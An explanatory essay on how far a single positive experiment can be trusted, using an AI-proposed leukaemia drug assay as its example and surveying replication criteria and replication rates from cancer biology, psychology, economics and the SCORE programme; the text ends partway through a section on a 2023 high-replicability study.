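# How reliable is a single experimental confirmation? Replication rates and the testing of AI-generated hypotheses

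## What one positive experiment shows, and what replication projects test

Replication means repeating an experiment with new data to see whether its result appears again. Researchers in psychology, economics, cancer biology and general biomedicine have run large projects that repeat published experiments. A project's replication rate is the share of findings that hold up by a stated criterion. These rates bear on how far to trust a single positive laboratory result before anyone repeats it. AI systems now add to the number of such results by proposing hypotheses that a laboratory may test only once.

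Google's Co-Scientist, which runs on the company's Gemini language models, is one of these systems. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025) asked it to rank existing compounds that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia (AML), an aggressive blood cancer, but had no earlier laboratory evidence for that disease. Specialists picked three from the top of the list. One, KIRA6, blocks a protein called IRE1α, which other researchers had already explored as a target in AML, though not with this compound. In a laboratory test of cell survival, KIRA6 suppressed leukaemia cells, one type very strongly, while the other two compounds did little. Nature Asia lists the paper as a *Nature* article of 19 May 2026.

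A reader might conclude from this that KIRA6 kills this type of leukaemia cell. How likely that claim is to hold up in a second, independent test depends on what the first test measured and how many times the laboratory really measured it.

### Inside the experiment

An assay is a laboratory test that measures one defined quantity, in this case the share of cells that survive a drug. The researchers put 5,000 to 10,000 cells into each well of a plastic plate, added the compound at eight concentrations, and waited two to four days. They then added a reagent that living cells convert into a coloured substance, and measured how much light each well absorbed. Less colour means fewer active cells. The assay can't distinguish dead cells from cells that have stopped dividing, so saying the compound "kills" cells already goes slightly beyond what the test measured.

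A reading like this needs a control, a comparison that differs from the treated sample only in the thing under test. The control wells here received the liquid used to dissolve the drug, but no drug. Without them, poor growth across the whole plate would look like an effect of the drug. The researchers also tested the compound on TK6, a line of non-leukaemic blood-derived cells, to see whether it harmed leukaemia cells in particular or cells in general. They reported the concentration that halves viability, so a lower figure means a more potent effect.

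| Cell line | Type | KIRA6 concentration that halved viability |
|---|---|---|
| KG-1a | leukaemia | 10 nM |
| NOMO-1 | leukaemia | 144 nM |
| TK6 | non-leukaemic control | 180 nM |
| HL-60 | leukaemia | 870 nM |
| MOLM-13 | leukaemia | 1,750 nM |

The 18-fold gap between KG-1a and the control is an effect size, a measure of how large a difference is. Gottweis and colleagues read it as a sign that some dose might harm the leukaemia and spare healthy cells. But in the same table, the control cells were more sensitive to KIRA6 than two of the four leukaemia lines and almost as sensitive as a third, so the case for a selective effect depends on KG-1a alone. The paper's curves for the two failed compounds come from MOLM-13, the line in which KIRA6 was weakest.

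How far we can trust an effect size depends on the number of independent observations behind it, which biologists call N. N should count experimental units, the smallest things that researchers independently give a treatment. *What exactly is 'N' in cell culture and animal experiments?* (Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò, 2018) sets three conditions for an experimental unit: researchers assign each unit to its treatment independently, they apply the treatment to each unit separately, and the units do not influence one another. Cells in the same well fail the last two conditions, because a single dose of the drug reaches all of them and they compete for the same nutrients. Ten thousand cells in a well therefore count as one unit at most, and counting them as more is called pseudoreplication. In the paper's example, weighing one male and one female mouse brain five times each gives ten measurements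 but cannot show whether brain weight differs between the sexes.

The mistake is common. Lazic and colleagues checked 200 papers in which researchers had treated parent animals and measured the offspring, and found that 22 per cent used the right experimental unit. Another 46 per cent inflated the sample size, and the rest gave too little information to judge. *Experimental Designs for Preclinical Neuroscience Experiments* lists more false positives among the consequences of inflating the sample size.

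In cell culture experiments, each well can count as an experimental unit, but Lazic and colleagues recommend repeating the whole procedure on several days and counting each day once, because results often depend on conditions that change from run to run. The KIRA6 figures are labeled "n = 3 biologically independent experiments", while the methods describe three wells per dose. By the stricter count, N is three if these were separate runs and one if they were wells on the same plate.

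A claim about a kind of cell also needs testing in several cell lines of that kind, because any two lines differ in many ways. Gottweis and colleagues suggest that KIRA6 may work best on primitive, stem-like leukaemia cells, but KG-1a is the only line of that sort in their panel. KG-1a's sensitivity could come from its primitive state or from another feature of the line, and repeating the test in more wells or on more days would not show which.

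### Chance: p-values, false positives and power

Many experiments compare a treated group with a control group and summarise the comparison in a p-value. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) defines the p-value as the probability of getting data at least as far from the prediction as the observed data, if every assumption behind the calculation holds. One assumption is usually the null hypothesis, that the treatment has no effect. Another is that nobody chose which analysis to present after seeing the results. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p is 0.05 or below.

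A p-value is calculated by assuming that the null hypothesis is true, so a p-value of 0.01 does not mean that the null hypothesis has a 1 per cent chance of being true. Statistical significance also does not measure the size of an effect. *On p-Values and Statistical Significance* compares two drug trials that both found a 30 per cent lower risk of death. The larger trial gave p = 0.001, while the smaller one missed the 0.05 threshold.

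A false positive is a positive result for an effect that does not exist. With a cut-off of 0.05, about five in every hundred properly conducted tests of useless treatments will be significant. The chance of at least one false positive grows with the number of tests, and reaches 14 per cent for a laboratory that tests three inactive compounds (1 − 0.95³). Selective reporting, pseudoreplication and faulty assays add to this risk, and the p-value does not account for them.

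Power is the probability that a test gives a significant result when an effect of a given size is real. Replication teams often plan for a power of 0.80, so one in five real effects of the planned size will fail to replicate by chance alone. Power falls quickly if the original experiment exaggerated the effect. By the usual normal approximation, a study with 0.80 power for the reported effect has only about 0.29 if the true effect is half as large.

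The same arithmetic shows why a p-value is a poor guide to whether a second test will reach significance. If a result has p = 0.05 and we assume, generously, that the true effect is exactly the size observed, a repeat with the same sample size has an even chance of reaching significance, because its estimate is equally likely to land above or below the threshold. For p = 0.01 the chance is about 73 per cent, well below the 99 per cent that people tend to expect.

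### Observed, repeatable, true

The sentence "the experiment confirmed the hypothesis" can cover three different claims, and evidence for one of them may leave the others untouched.

The most modest claim is that the laboratory observed the result. Checking it takes no new experiment, only fitting the same curve to the original light readings to see whether the result is again 10 nM. This is reproduction, and it catches errors in calculation or code. In *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*, Errington, Denis and colleagues distinguish it from robustness, meaning that a different but reasonable analysis of the same data gives the same finding, and from replicability, which requires new data. Even a perfect reproduction of the KIRA6 curves would not show how a fresh batch of KG-1a cells would respond.

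Replication tests whether a result would recur in another laboratory. A success raises confidence that the finding is repeatable. A single failure cannot show why the result did not recur, and *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* sets out several possible explanations. The original result may have been noise, or the repeat may have missed a real effect through low power or poor execution. Both results may also be correct, if the effect depends on some condition, such as a supplier or a cell density, that nobody thought important.

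A finding can be replicable and the hypothesis still false. If KIRA6 slowed the chemistry that turns the reagent into colour, without harming the cells, every laboratory using the same assay would record the same false effect. If it killed KG-1a cells by acting on some protein other than IRE1α, the killing would recur but the explanation would be wrong. Even a correct explanation would not show that the compound helps patients. Binimetinib, another drug in the Co-Scientist experiments, halved viability in three of the four leukaemia lines at concentrations as low as 2 nM, but it had shown limited efficacy in an earlier phase II trial, where it was given alone to heavily pretreated patients whose leukaemia carried RAS mutations. Gottweis and colleagues propose it for a different group of patients, and they describe their cell experiments as a first check that cannot replace preclinical and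 clinical assessment.

### An experiment in the place of a proof

Merging these claims does most harm where people use the assay as the final check on what an AI system produces. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a formal version of such a check, called guaranteed-safe AI, for systems whose failures would be dangerous. The framework has a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification, which defines mathematically which effects are acceptable, and a verifier, which checks the system against the specification, relative to the world model, and issues a certificate that others can audit. The paper ranks verifiers from Level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, through ad-hoc testing at Level 1, up to a proof short enough for people to read at Level 10. It holds that strong guarantees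 need Level 8 or higher.

No verifier of that strength is available for the claim that KIRA6 kills KG-1a cells, since nobody has a mathematical model of the cell from which to prove it. An experiment has to take its place, with the hypothesis as the specification, living cells as the world model, and a positive reading as the certificate. By analogy with the scale that Dalrymple and colleagues use, one run of one assay sits near Level 1. A program of a few hundred lines can check a formal proof and return the same verdict every time. An assay has a false-positive rate and limited power, so the same hypothesis can pass one run and fail the next, and those error rates limit how strongly a pass supports the hypothesis.

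### How a replication project works

The error rates of a single laboratory's assay are seldom known, but researchers can use replication projects to measure how often whole experiments of a certain kind give the same result twice. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, which began in 2013, followed a broadly typical procedure that is unusually well documented.

Errington and colleagues selected 53 of the most cited and most read cancer biology papers from 2010 to 2012, leaving out those that reported only genomics, proteomics or high-throughput assays. They chose 193 experiments from the 53 papers, favoring the ones that supported each paper's main conclusions.

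For each paper that reached this stage, the team wrote a Registered Report with the full protocol and analysis plan, which reviewers had to accept before laboratory work began. This prevented the team from adjusting the analysis later to favor either a positive or a negative result. The team aimed for enough samples to have at least 0.80 power to detect the effect that the original paper had reported. Where a paper offered only a representative image and no numbers, they estimated the average from the image and tried a range of assumptions about the spread.

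Independent laboratories ran the experiments, using the original materials where they could get them. Reviewers then judged whether each laboratory had followed the plan, and were told to ignore whether the result had "succeeded". The last step was to compare the new result with the original.

Repeats of this kind never match the original experiment exactly. One of the selected papers tested a chemotherapy drug in mice with prostate tumours but gave no detailed protocol for producing the tumours, so the replicating laboratory used its own standard method. Such gaps are a reason to be cautious about any single failure to replicate. Replication rates also partly measure the effect of these gaps, because a finding that disappears when another competent laboratory fills in the missing details is of limited use to that laboratory.

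Most of the project's repeats were single attempts at many different findings, a design that *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* describes as wide and shallow. It gives a little information about each finding and much more about the field, which suits someone who has a new positive result and wants to know what usually happens to results like it. The past experiments used for that comparison are called the reference class. Their original positive results all looked convincing enough to publish, and the rate at which they replicated reflects everything that can go wrong between one laboratory and the next, including chance, flexible analysis, bad reagents and undocumented steps. A p-value accounts only for chance. Before anything else is known about a particular experiment, the replication rate of its reference class is therefore a better forecast of whether its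 result will replicate than its p-value.

The replication rate is only a starting estimate because the new result is not a random draw from the kind of results the project sampled. The cancer sample came from highly cited papers, most of them in the *Nature* family of journals, and its hypotheses came from human scientists. KIRA6 came from a machine's ranked list, and its effect was large in one cell line and weak in others. The rate also measures only whether a result recurs, and it depends on whether the project required an effect in the same direction, a significant effect, or one of similar size.

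## Deciding what counts as holding up

The choice between those requirements can change a replication rate several-fold. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, applied 13 pass-or-fail criteria to the replications of SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. Between 28.6 and 74.8 per cent of papers passed, depending on the criterion. In the cancer biology project, the range was 18 to 80 per cent for positive effects that the original papers had reported as numbers. Heyard, Pawel and colleagues (2025), in *A scoping review on metrics to quantify reproducibility*, collected 50 measures of reproducibility and found no single best one, because each suits a different question.

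### One invented pair, seven criteria

Suppose a laboratory compares a treated group with a control group and finds a difference of 1.2 standard deviations of the outcome, with a standard error of 0.5. The standard error is how far chance typically moves an estimate from the true value. A second laboratory repeats the experiment with four times as many experimental units, which halves the standard error to 0.25, and finds a difference of 0.35.

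An estimate divided by its standard error is called z. A z of 1.96 or more (or −1.96 or less) corresponds to p ≤ 0.05. The original has z = 2.4 and p = 0.016. A 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it, and 95% of intervals built this way contain the true effect. Small samples need a multiplier somewhat larger than 1.96. In the table, E₁ and s₁ are the original's estimate and standard error, and E₂ and s₂ are the replication's.

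| Criterion | Condition for success | Invented pair | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same direction | E₂ has the same sign as E₁ | both positive | pass |
| Significant in the same direction | same sign, and E₂/s₂ at least 1.96 in size | 0.35/0.25 = 1.4 | fail |
| Replication inside the original's confidence interval | E₂ within E₁ ± 1.96 s₁ | 0.35 in 0.22 to 2.18 | pass |
| Original inside the replication's confidence interval | E₁ within E₂ ± 1.96 s₂ | 1.2 not in −0.14 to 0.84 | fail |
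| Replication inside the original's prediction interval | E₂ within E₁ ± 1.96 √(s₁² + s₂²) | 0.35 in 0.10 to 2.30 | pass |
| Pooled estimate significant | (E₁/s₁² + E₂/s₂²) ÷ √(1/s₁² + 1/s₂²) at least 1.96 | pooled effect 0.52, z = 2.3 | pass |
| Ratio of effect sizes | E₂/E₁, with no fixed cut-off | 0.29 | 71% smaller |

### Direction and significance

A project can judge whether a replication found an effect in the same direction as the original even when the original paper shows only a representative image and gives no numbers, but this test is very easy to pass. If the true effect is zero, the second estimate is equally likely to land above or below zero, so half of all noise passes. A field in which 60 per cent of findings were real and 40 per cent were noise would score 80 per cent on direction if every real effect came out the right way round. Some outcomes can also go only one way,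 because a phenomenon is either absent or present, and then any trace of it counts as a success.

Requiring a significant result in the same direction screens out far more noise, since only 2.5 per cent of replications of a non-existent effect will pass by chance. This criterion also comes closest to what researchers mean when they say that something replicated. In SCORE, its correlation with the replication teams' own verdicts was 0.98.

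The less power a replication has, the less we learn when it fails to reach significance. In the invented pair, the second experiment had more than 99 per cent power to detect an effect of 1.2, 67 per cent for an effect half that size, and 29 per cent for an effect of 0.35. Its failure is therefore strong evidence against an effect of 1.2 but almost no evidence against one of 0.35. If the second laboratory had used twice as many units and found the same 0.35, z would have been 1.98 and the replication would have counted as a success. Conversely, a very large replication can count as a success even when the effect is too small to matter, such as 0.05 with a standard error of 0.02.

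### Intervals, and why a vague original is hard to contradict

An original study's 95% confidence interval usually contains fewer than 95% of replication means, contrary to what many people expect. The interval allows for chance error in the original but not in the replication, so the mean of a small replication will often fall outside it by chance alone. Spence and Stanley (2016), in *Prediction Interval*, simulated 50,000 pairs of studies for each combination of sample sizes, drawing both studies in a pair from the same population. The original's interval contained about 84% of replication means when the two studies were the same size, and 33% when the original had 500 observations and the replication had 25.

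Checking whether the original estimate falls inside the replication's interval has the same fault in reverse, because it treats the original estimate as exact. Even if both laboratories in the invented pair had measured the same true effect, the original estimate would fall outside the replication's interval 38 per cent of the time. The failure in the table is therefore weak evidence that the two results conflict. A replication that finds a much larger effect than the original also fails this criterion, though a person deciding whether to trust the finding would rarely consider that a failure.

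The prediction interval allows for chance error in both studies by adding their squared standard errors. In the simulations by Spence and Stanley, it contained about 95 per cent of replication results at every combination of sample sizes. Researchers can also express the comparison as a p-value, which the cancer biology project labelled *p*orig. For the invented pair, the gap of 0.85 is 1.52 times its standard error of 0.56, so *p*orig is 0.13. If two laboratories measured the same effect with this precision, their results would differ by at least 0.85 about one time in eight.

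The prediction interval is widest when the original is least informative. However large the replication, the interval can't be narrower than the original's confidence interval, so a huge replication that pinned the effect at 0.25, about a fifth of the reported size, would still count as consistent with 1.2. If the original's standard error had been 0.6, its result would still have been significant (z = 2), but the prediction interval would have run from −0.07 to 2.47, and a replication that found an effect of zero would have passed. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* describes it as somewhat ironic that the more uncertain the original finding is, the harder it is for a replication to disconfirm it. A pass therefore means only that the two results do not detectably disagree, which can happen even when there is no effect.

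### Pooling and shrinkage

Pooling combines both experiments into one estimate, weighting each by its precision. The replication in the invented pair has a quarter of the original's squared standard error, so it counts four times as much, and the pooled effect is (4 × 1.2 + 16 × 0.35)/20 = 0.52. If both estimates were unbiased, this would be the best available summary of the two experiments.

Published original estimates are usually biased, because journals and authors favour significant results. Suppose the true effect is 0.5 and many laboratories test it with a standard error of 0.5, but only those with a significant positive result publish. Under the usual normal approximation, the published estimates will average about 1.25. Pooling such an original with an unbiased replication that has four times its weight gives about 0.65 on average, still 30 per cent too high. The bias also makes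 it easy for the pooled result to be significant. If an original has z = 3 and an equally precise replication finds zero effect, the pooled z is 2.1 and the finding counts as replicated.

Held (2018), in *A New Standard for the Analysis and Design of Replication Studies*, objects to pooling. He argues that a replication is a challenge to the original study, so it makes little sense to take the original at face value when judging the outcome. Muradchanian, Hoekstra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating meta-analysis as a replication success measure*, tested pooling against two large replication projects. They used each original study to calculate the probability that the pooled result would count as a success, then compared these forecasts with the actual replications. Pooling performed poorly as a measure of success.

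Unlike the pass-or-fail criteria, the ratio of effect sizes shows how much of the original effect the replication found. But 0.29 looks more precise than it is. Even if we treat the original estimate of 1.2 as exact, the replication's confidence interval allows anything from −12 to 70 per cent of the original effect. The ratio also depends on the scale. When a correlation drops from 0.5 to 0.25, it halves, but the share of variance it explains, which is its square, falls by three quarters. Because of the filter on publication, we should expect ratios below 1 even for real effects, so a smaller effect in the replication does not by itself show that a finding is false.

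### Two tests designed for replications

Held's alternative, the sceptical p-value, is based on an imagined sceptic who expects effects to be near zero. The method calculates how strong that expectation must be to make the original result unconvincing, and the replication succeeds if its result would surprise that sceptic. For the invented pair, at the 5 per cent level, the sceptic is 95 per cent sure that the effect lies between −1.39 and 1.39, so a result of 0.35 would not be surprising.

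The sceptical p-value removes the need to fix a level beforehand. Writing z₁ and z₂ for the two studies' z-values, Held finds the value z_S that is smaller than both in size and satisfies

(z₁²/z_S² − 1) × (z₂²/z_S² − 1) = s₁²/s₂²

and converts z_S to a p-value in the ordinary way. The invented pair gives z_S = 1.02 and a sceptical p-value of 0.31, a clear failure. In Held's own example, an original effect of 0.57 (p = 0.0005) is followed by an equally precise replication effect of 0.33 (p = 0.046). Both are significant, but the sceptical p-value is 0.083, partly because the second effect is so much smaller.

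This standard is strict for both the original and the replication. If the second laboratory had repeated the invented original at the same size and got exactly 1.2 again, the sceptical p-value would still have been 0.09. An identical repeat can bring the sceptical p-value under 0.05 only if the original's p-value is below about 0.0056.

The small-telescopes test, which Simonsohn proposed in 2015, addresses the problem of vague originals. As Tyner and colleagues describe it, the researcher calculates the effect that the original study would have had only 33 per cent power to detect, then tests whether the replication's effect is significantly smaller. If it is, the original experiment was too small to have provided evidence for an effect of the size that the replication found, and the replication counts as a failure. In the invented pair, the threshold effect is 0.76 and the one-sided p-value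 is 0.051, so the replication narrowly avoids failing. With power set at exactly one third instead of 33 per cent, the p-value is 0.049 and it fails. Because rounding the power changes the result, a pass or fail gives little information about a borderline pair.

### Which criterion for which decision

Counting how many criteria a replication meets does not solve the problem. The cancer biology project did this with five criteria (all those in the table except direction and the ratio) and treated meeting three or more as success overall. By that rule the invented replication succeeds with three, although it was not significant and its effect was 71 per cent smaller than the original's. Two of those passes come from the original's wide margin of error, and the third comes from including the original's possibly inflated estimate in the total. Because all three depend on the original, counting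 them separately overstates the support.

The simulation study *How best to quantify replication success* compared how often several criteria detect real effects and how often they report effects that do not exist, including under publication bias. According to Heyard and colleagues, no criterion performed best under all conditions. It is sensible to choose a criterion that suits the purpose before the second experiment begins. Otherwise, with a pair of results like the invented one, anyone can pick the criterion that gives the verdict they prefer.

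**A go or no-go decision** needs a replication with adequate power and a significant result in the same direction as the original. Someone deciding whether to keep working on a compound mainly needs to know whether there is an effect, and this criterion rarely mistakes noise for an effect and doesn't count the original result as evidence. The power should be adequate for the smallest effect worth pursuing, since the original's estimate is probably inflated. If that smallest effect is 0.5, the invented replication had only 52 per cent power, so it was about as likely to fail as to succeed even if an effect of that size is real. An experiment with twice as many units would have 80 per cent power, and running it is better than abandoning the compound or pressing on. The published rate to use for this kind of decision is the share of replications that were significant in the same direction, along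 with the power those replications had.

**A dose or design decision** needs the effect size from the replication, with its interval. The number of experimental units required varies with the inverse square of the effect, so a follow-up planned for an effect of 0.35 needs about twelve times as many units as one planned for 1.2. For a dose decision, suppose a second laboratory found that KIRA6 halved the viability of KG-1a leukaemia cells at 60 nM instead of 10 nM, and that of the control cells at 180 nM, as before. The leukaemia cells would still be more sensitive, but the margin for sparing healthy cells would have shrunk from 18-fold to threefold.

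**A test of consistency** needs the prediction interval. This interval is the one to use when two laboratories get different results and someone must decide whether to spend months looking for a difference in reagents or protocol. In the invented pair, the gap is within the range expected from chance, so there is nothing yet to explain. Spence and Stanley point out that researchers can calculate the interval before the replication, from the original result and the two sample sizes. If the interval includes zero, a replication that finds no effect will count as consistent, so the second experiment has to be large enough to settle the question on its own.

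## How often findings in psychology, economics and other social sciences replicate

Social scientists have run most of the large replication projects. Nearly all of them report how many replications found a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original, the criterion that suits a go or no-go decision on a new finding.

### The projects before SCORE

*Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) reported repeats of 100 studies from the 2008 issues of three psychology journals. By default, each team repeated the last experiment in an article, on the reasoning that the first is often a preliminary demonstration. The teams used the original materials where they could get them, sent their plans to the original authors for comment, and registered the plans publicly before collecting data.

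Of the 100 original studies, 97 had claimed a positive effect. The replications had average power of 92 per cent, so about 89 of the 97 should have been significant again if every effect were real and as large as reported, but only 35 were. The project converted effects to correlation coefficients, written r, which run from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect one. The average r fell from 0.40 in the original studies to 0.20 in the replications.

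Effects in cognitive psychology, which studies things like memory and attention, replicated more often than those in social psychology (21 of 42, against 14 of 55). The paper attributes this partly to weaker original effects in social psychology. Another possible reason is that cognitive psychologists often measure the same person under every condition, which removes much of the variation caused by differences between people.

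Early replication results were better in economics. Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in Economics*, repeated all 18 between-subject laboratory experiments that two leading economics journals had published from 2011 to 2014. Eleven replicated (61 per cent), and the effects were on average 66 per cent as large as the originals. They suggest the result was relatively good because experimental economists pay participants according to what they do, avoid deceiving them, and persuaded journals early on to print the full instructions. But with 18 experiments, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the replication rate runs from about 39 to 80 per cent.

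In a later project, *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science*, Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2018) repeated 21 experiments from the two journals. Thirteen replicated, and effects across all 21 averaged about half their original size. Because the team expected the original estimates to be inflated, it planned the first stage to have 90 per cent power to detect an effect three quarters as large as the one reported. Its samples were on average about five times the size of the originals. The team estimated that 67 per cent of the original findings were true positives and that the true effects were 71 per cent as large as reported. Multiplying these gives 48 per cent, close to the observed average, so effects shrank both because some findings were false and because the real ones had been exaggerated.

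These projects tested each finding once. The Many Labs series, which began in 2014, had dozens of laboratories test the same few findings, which gives a precise answer about each one but much less information about the field. In the first round, Klein and colleagues found that 10 of 13 effects replicated consistently. Ebersole and colleagues replicated 3 of 10 in *Many Labs 3* (2016). *Many Labs 2* (2018), with more than 15,000 participants, replicated 15 of 28, and the median effect fell from 0.60 standard deviations in the original studies to 0.15 in the replications. In that study, effects close to zero overall were usually close to zero at every site, so the failures rarely came from averaging sites with a strong effect and sites with none.

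### SCORE

The largest project so far is SCORE, a US defence-funded programme whose replications appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. It began with a stratified random sample of 3,900 papers published in 62 journals from 2009 to 2018. It made 1,500 of these eligible for replication, with 600 drawn at random in a first phase and another 900 added in a second phase without a further random draw. Research teams started work on 198 papers and finished 164, which contained 274 claims. Of the finished papers, 139 came from the first phase. The teams also made the sample less random by choosing papers they had the money and expertise to repeat. Psychology made up 24 per cent of the original sample and 35 per cent of the finished replications.

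Each team wrote a plan, and an independent editor sent it to reviewers, including at least one of the original authors if they agreed. The teams registered their plans before starting. Some collected new data, and others analyzed existing data that the original researchers had not used, such as a different survey.

*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* reports that 151 of 274 claims (55.1 per cent) replicated with a significant result in the original pattern. Weighting each paper equally, regardless of how many claims it contributed, gives a rate of 49.3 per cent (confidence interval 43.8 to 54.7). This rate is lower because papers that contributed many claims did better than papers that contributed one.

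Another 40.4 per cent of papers, by the same weighting, gave no significant effect, and 9.7 per cent gave a significant effect in the opposite direction. Chance can't account for most of those reversals, because when there is no effect, only about 2.5 per cent of tests come out significant in any one direction. The rest probably reflect differences between the original study and the replication, such as a different population or decade, or a flaw in one of them. A significant reversal in a second experiment is therefore worth investigating, whereas a null result may need only a larger sample.

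SCORE's replications had median power of 99.6 per cent to detect the original effect, but that figure assumes the original effect sizes were accurate. The median r fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. The median replication had 545 observations, which by the usual approximation gives only about 65 per cent power to detect an r of 0.10. The median original study had 206 observations, which gives about 95 per cent power for an r of 0.25 and 30 per cent for an r of 0.10. So some of the failed replications probably tested real effects that were much smaller than reported, and many of the original studies were too small to detect such effects reliably.

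The differences between disciplines were modest:

| Discipline | Papers repeated | Replicated | Median r, original | Median r, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 13 | 63.1% | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Political science | 15 | 52.0% | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Sociology | 18 | 51.1% | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Psychology | 58 | 49.0% | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Business | 36 | 47.2% | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Economics | 24 | 42.5% | 0.28 | 0.13 |

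A statistical test found no sign that the true replication rates differ between fields (p = 0.76). Education had the highest rate, but with only 13 papers, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 40 to above 80 per cent. Papers can replicate even when their effects are tiny. In sociology, half the papers replicated, yet the median replication effect was an r of 0.03, which corresponds to about a thousandth of the variation in the outcome. Most of the sociology replications used existing data, and a large enough dataset can make a tiny effect statistically significant.

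Economics had the highest replication rate of any field in 2016 and has the lowest in SCORE. The samples were small (18 and 24 papers), so chance could produce that gap, but the two projects also sampled different work. The 2016 project covered only laboratory experiments from two journals, while SCORE's economics category covered nine journals, including finance journals, and any quantitative method. Anyone choosing a reference class should therefore consider the kind of study a project repeated before its field.

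As with the invented pair of experiments, the replication rate depended more on the criterion than on the discipline. SCORE's highest rate, 74.8 per cent, came from pooling each original study with its replication, and its lowest, 28.6 per cent, came from checking whether the original effect fell inside the replication's confidence interval.

SCORE also checked findings without collecting new data. The Center for Open Science, the non-profit that coordinated the replications, reports in *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) that other teams re-ran the original analysis for 143 papers. They reproduced the published result at least approximately for 74 per cent of the papers and precisely for 54 per cent. In a separate exercise, independent analysts chose their own reasonable methods for data from 100 papers, and 74 per cent of their analyses led to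 the original conclusion. So some of the unreliability appears even without new data. The programme found only weak relationships among its measures of credibility.

### Why an earlier count gave 64 per cent

SCORE's rate looks low beside the widely quoted 64 per cent in *Replicability, robustness, and reproducibility in psychological science*, a 2022 review by Nosek and colleagues. That is the share of 307 pooled replications of psychology findings that were significant in the same direction as the original. The replication effects were on average 68 per cent as large as the original effects.

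| Source | Findings | Significant in same direction | Size of effect relative to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Science Collaboration, psychology | 97 | 36% | 49% |
| Camerer and colleagues, economics, 2016 | 18 | 61% | 66% |
| Camerer and colleagues, *Nature* and *Science*, 2018 | 21 | 62% | about 50% |
| *Many Labs 2*, psychology | 28 | 54% | 25% |
| Pooled count of 2022, psychology | 307 | 64% | 68% |
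| SCORE, by claim | 274 | 55% | 54% |
| SCORE, by paper | 164 | 49% | 42% |

The last column is a rough guide, because some projects compared averages and others compared medians.

The method of counting explains some of the gap. A pooled count gives each replication equal weight, so SCORE's rate by claim, 55 per cent, is the closer comparison. SCORE's wider range of disciplines does not explain the gap, since its psychology papers replicated at 49 per cent, the same rate as the whole sample.

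Most of the remaining gap probably comes from which findings were pooled. The 2015 psychology project and the first three Many Labs rounds together had 63 successes in 148 attempts, or 43 per cent, so a pool that reaches 64 per cent must include many findings that replicate more often. Links between personality traits and life outcomes are one example. When Soto repeated 78 of them in 2019, 87 per cent were significant in the expected direction. These links are simple correlations between questionnaire answers, and he tested them on large samples, so a subtle experiment with 40 students should not be expected to replicate as often.

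SCORE is a better guide to what happens to a typical published claim, because its organisers drew papers at random from journals before narrowing the choice to those that were feasible to replicate. Tyner and colleagues, who reported its results, also describe the earlier record less favourably than the pooled count suggests, with about half of well-powered replications succeeding and effects about half the original size. Tim Parker, a biologist who was not involved in SCORE, told The New York Times (2026) that its rate was in line with earlier, smaller studies.

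### Were the replications faithful?

The best-known objection to these rates is that the replications did not faithfully repeat the original experiments. Gilbert, King and colleagues made it in a 2016 comment on the 2015 psychology project. In one of their examples, the original study asked Israelis to imagine the consequences of military service, while the replication asked Americans to imagine the consequences of a honeymoon. They also found that replications whose plans the original authors had endorsed succeeded about 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 15 per cent for the others. If unfaithful replications caused most of the failures, the low rate would not show that the field's original findings were unreliable.

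Anderson and colleagues replied on behalf of the project that the comparison was only a correlation. Authors who suspect that their finding is fragile may be less willing to endorse any attempt to repeat it, so endorsement could be correlated with success even if the protocol made no difference. The 2015 data gave little sign that better teams got better results, since success was barely correlated with the replicating team's expertise (−0.10) or its own rating of the replication's quality (−0.07). Findings that were harder to repeat did replicate somewhat less often (−0.22), so problems of execution may explain some of the failures.

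*Many Labs 5* (Ebersole et al., 2020) tested the objection experimentally. The researchers took ten of the 2015 replications whose designs the original authors had criticised in advance, only one of which had given a significant result. They revised the protocols, put them through expert peer review, and ran both the old and revised versions in several laboratories. The revisions made almost no difference to the median r, which was 0.04 with the old protocols and 0.05 with the revised ones, compared with 0.37 in the original studies.

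Ten disputed studies are too few to settle the question for psychology as a whole, and peer review can only fix faults that somebody notices. Some differences between a replication and the original study are also unavoidable. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 study of American political behaviour that used President Obama as its stimulus. A team repeating it today could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country, and the right choice depends on what made the stimulus work. As with the gaps in laboratory protocols, this objection matters less to someone who wants to use a finding than to someone defending the original authors.

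### Repeating only the positive results

Another objection concerns how to interpret the replication rate, even if the replications themselves are sound. The projects mainly repeated positive results, and results that cross a significance threshold partly by luck tend to be smaller the second time. This effect, called regression to the mean, would occur even if every researcher had been careful and honest, so some of the decline in effect size does not reflect the quality of the research.

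SCORE estimated how much its own selection could have contributed. For a subsample of 200 papers, the team extracted every claim, whether or not it was significant. Of 3,066 claims, 2,747 (89.6 per cent) were significant, so repeating only positive claims excluded about one in ten. Tyner and colleagues conclude that some regression to the mean should be expected.

If nine in ten published tests are significant, but only about half of the positive claims are significant again in samples that are usually larger, the published tests are unlikely to be a complete record of what researchers tried. Most of the selection probably took place before SCORE drew its sample, as authors and journals filtered out disappointing results. Regression to the mean is a good reason not to accuse the original researchers of misconduct, but it doesn't restore confidence in their estimates. Any result selected because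 it was positive is likely to weaken in the same way when it is tested again.

### A high rate that did not stand

*High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable* (Protzko and colleagues, 2023) seemed to show that careful methods could solve the problem of low replication rates. It reported on 16 new findings from four laboratories that used large samples, registered their plans in advance and shared their materials. The replications were significant 86 per cent of the time, and the effects were 97 per cent as large as in the first tests.

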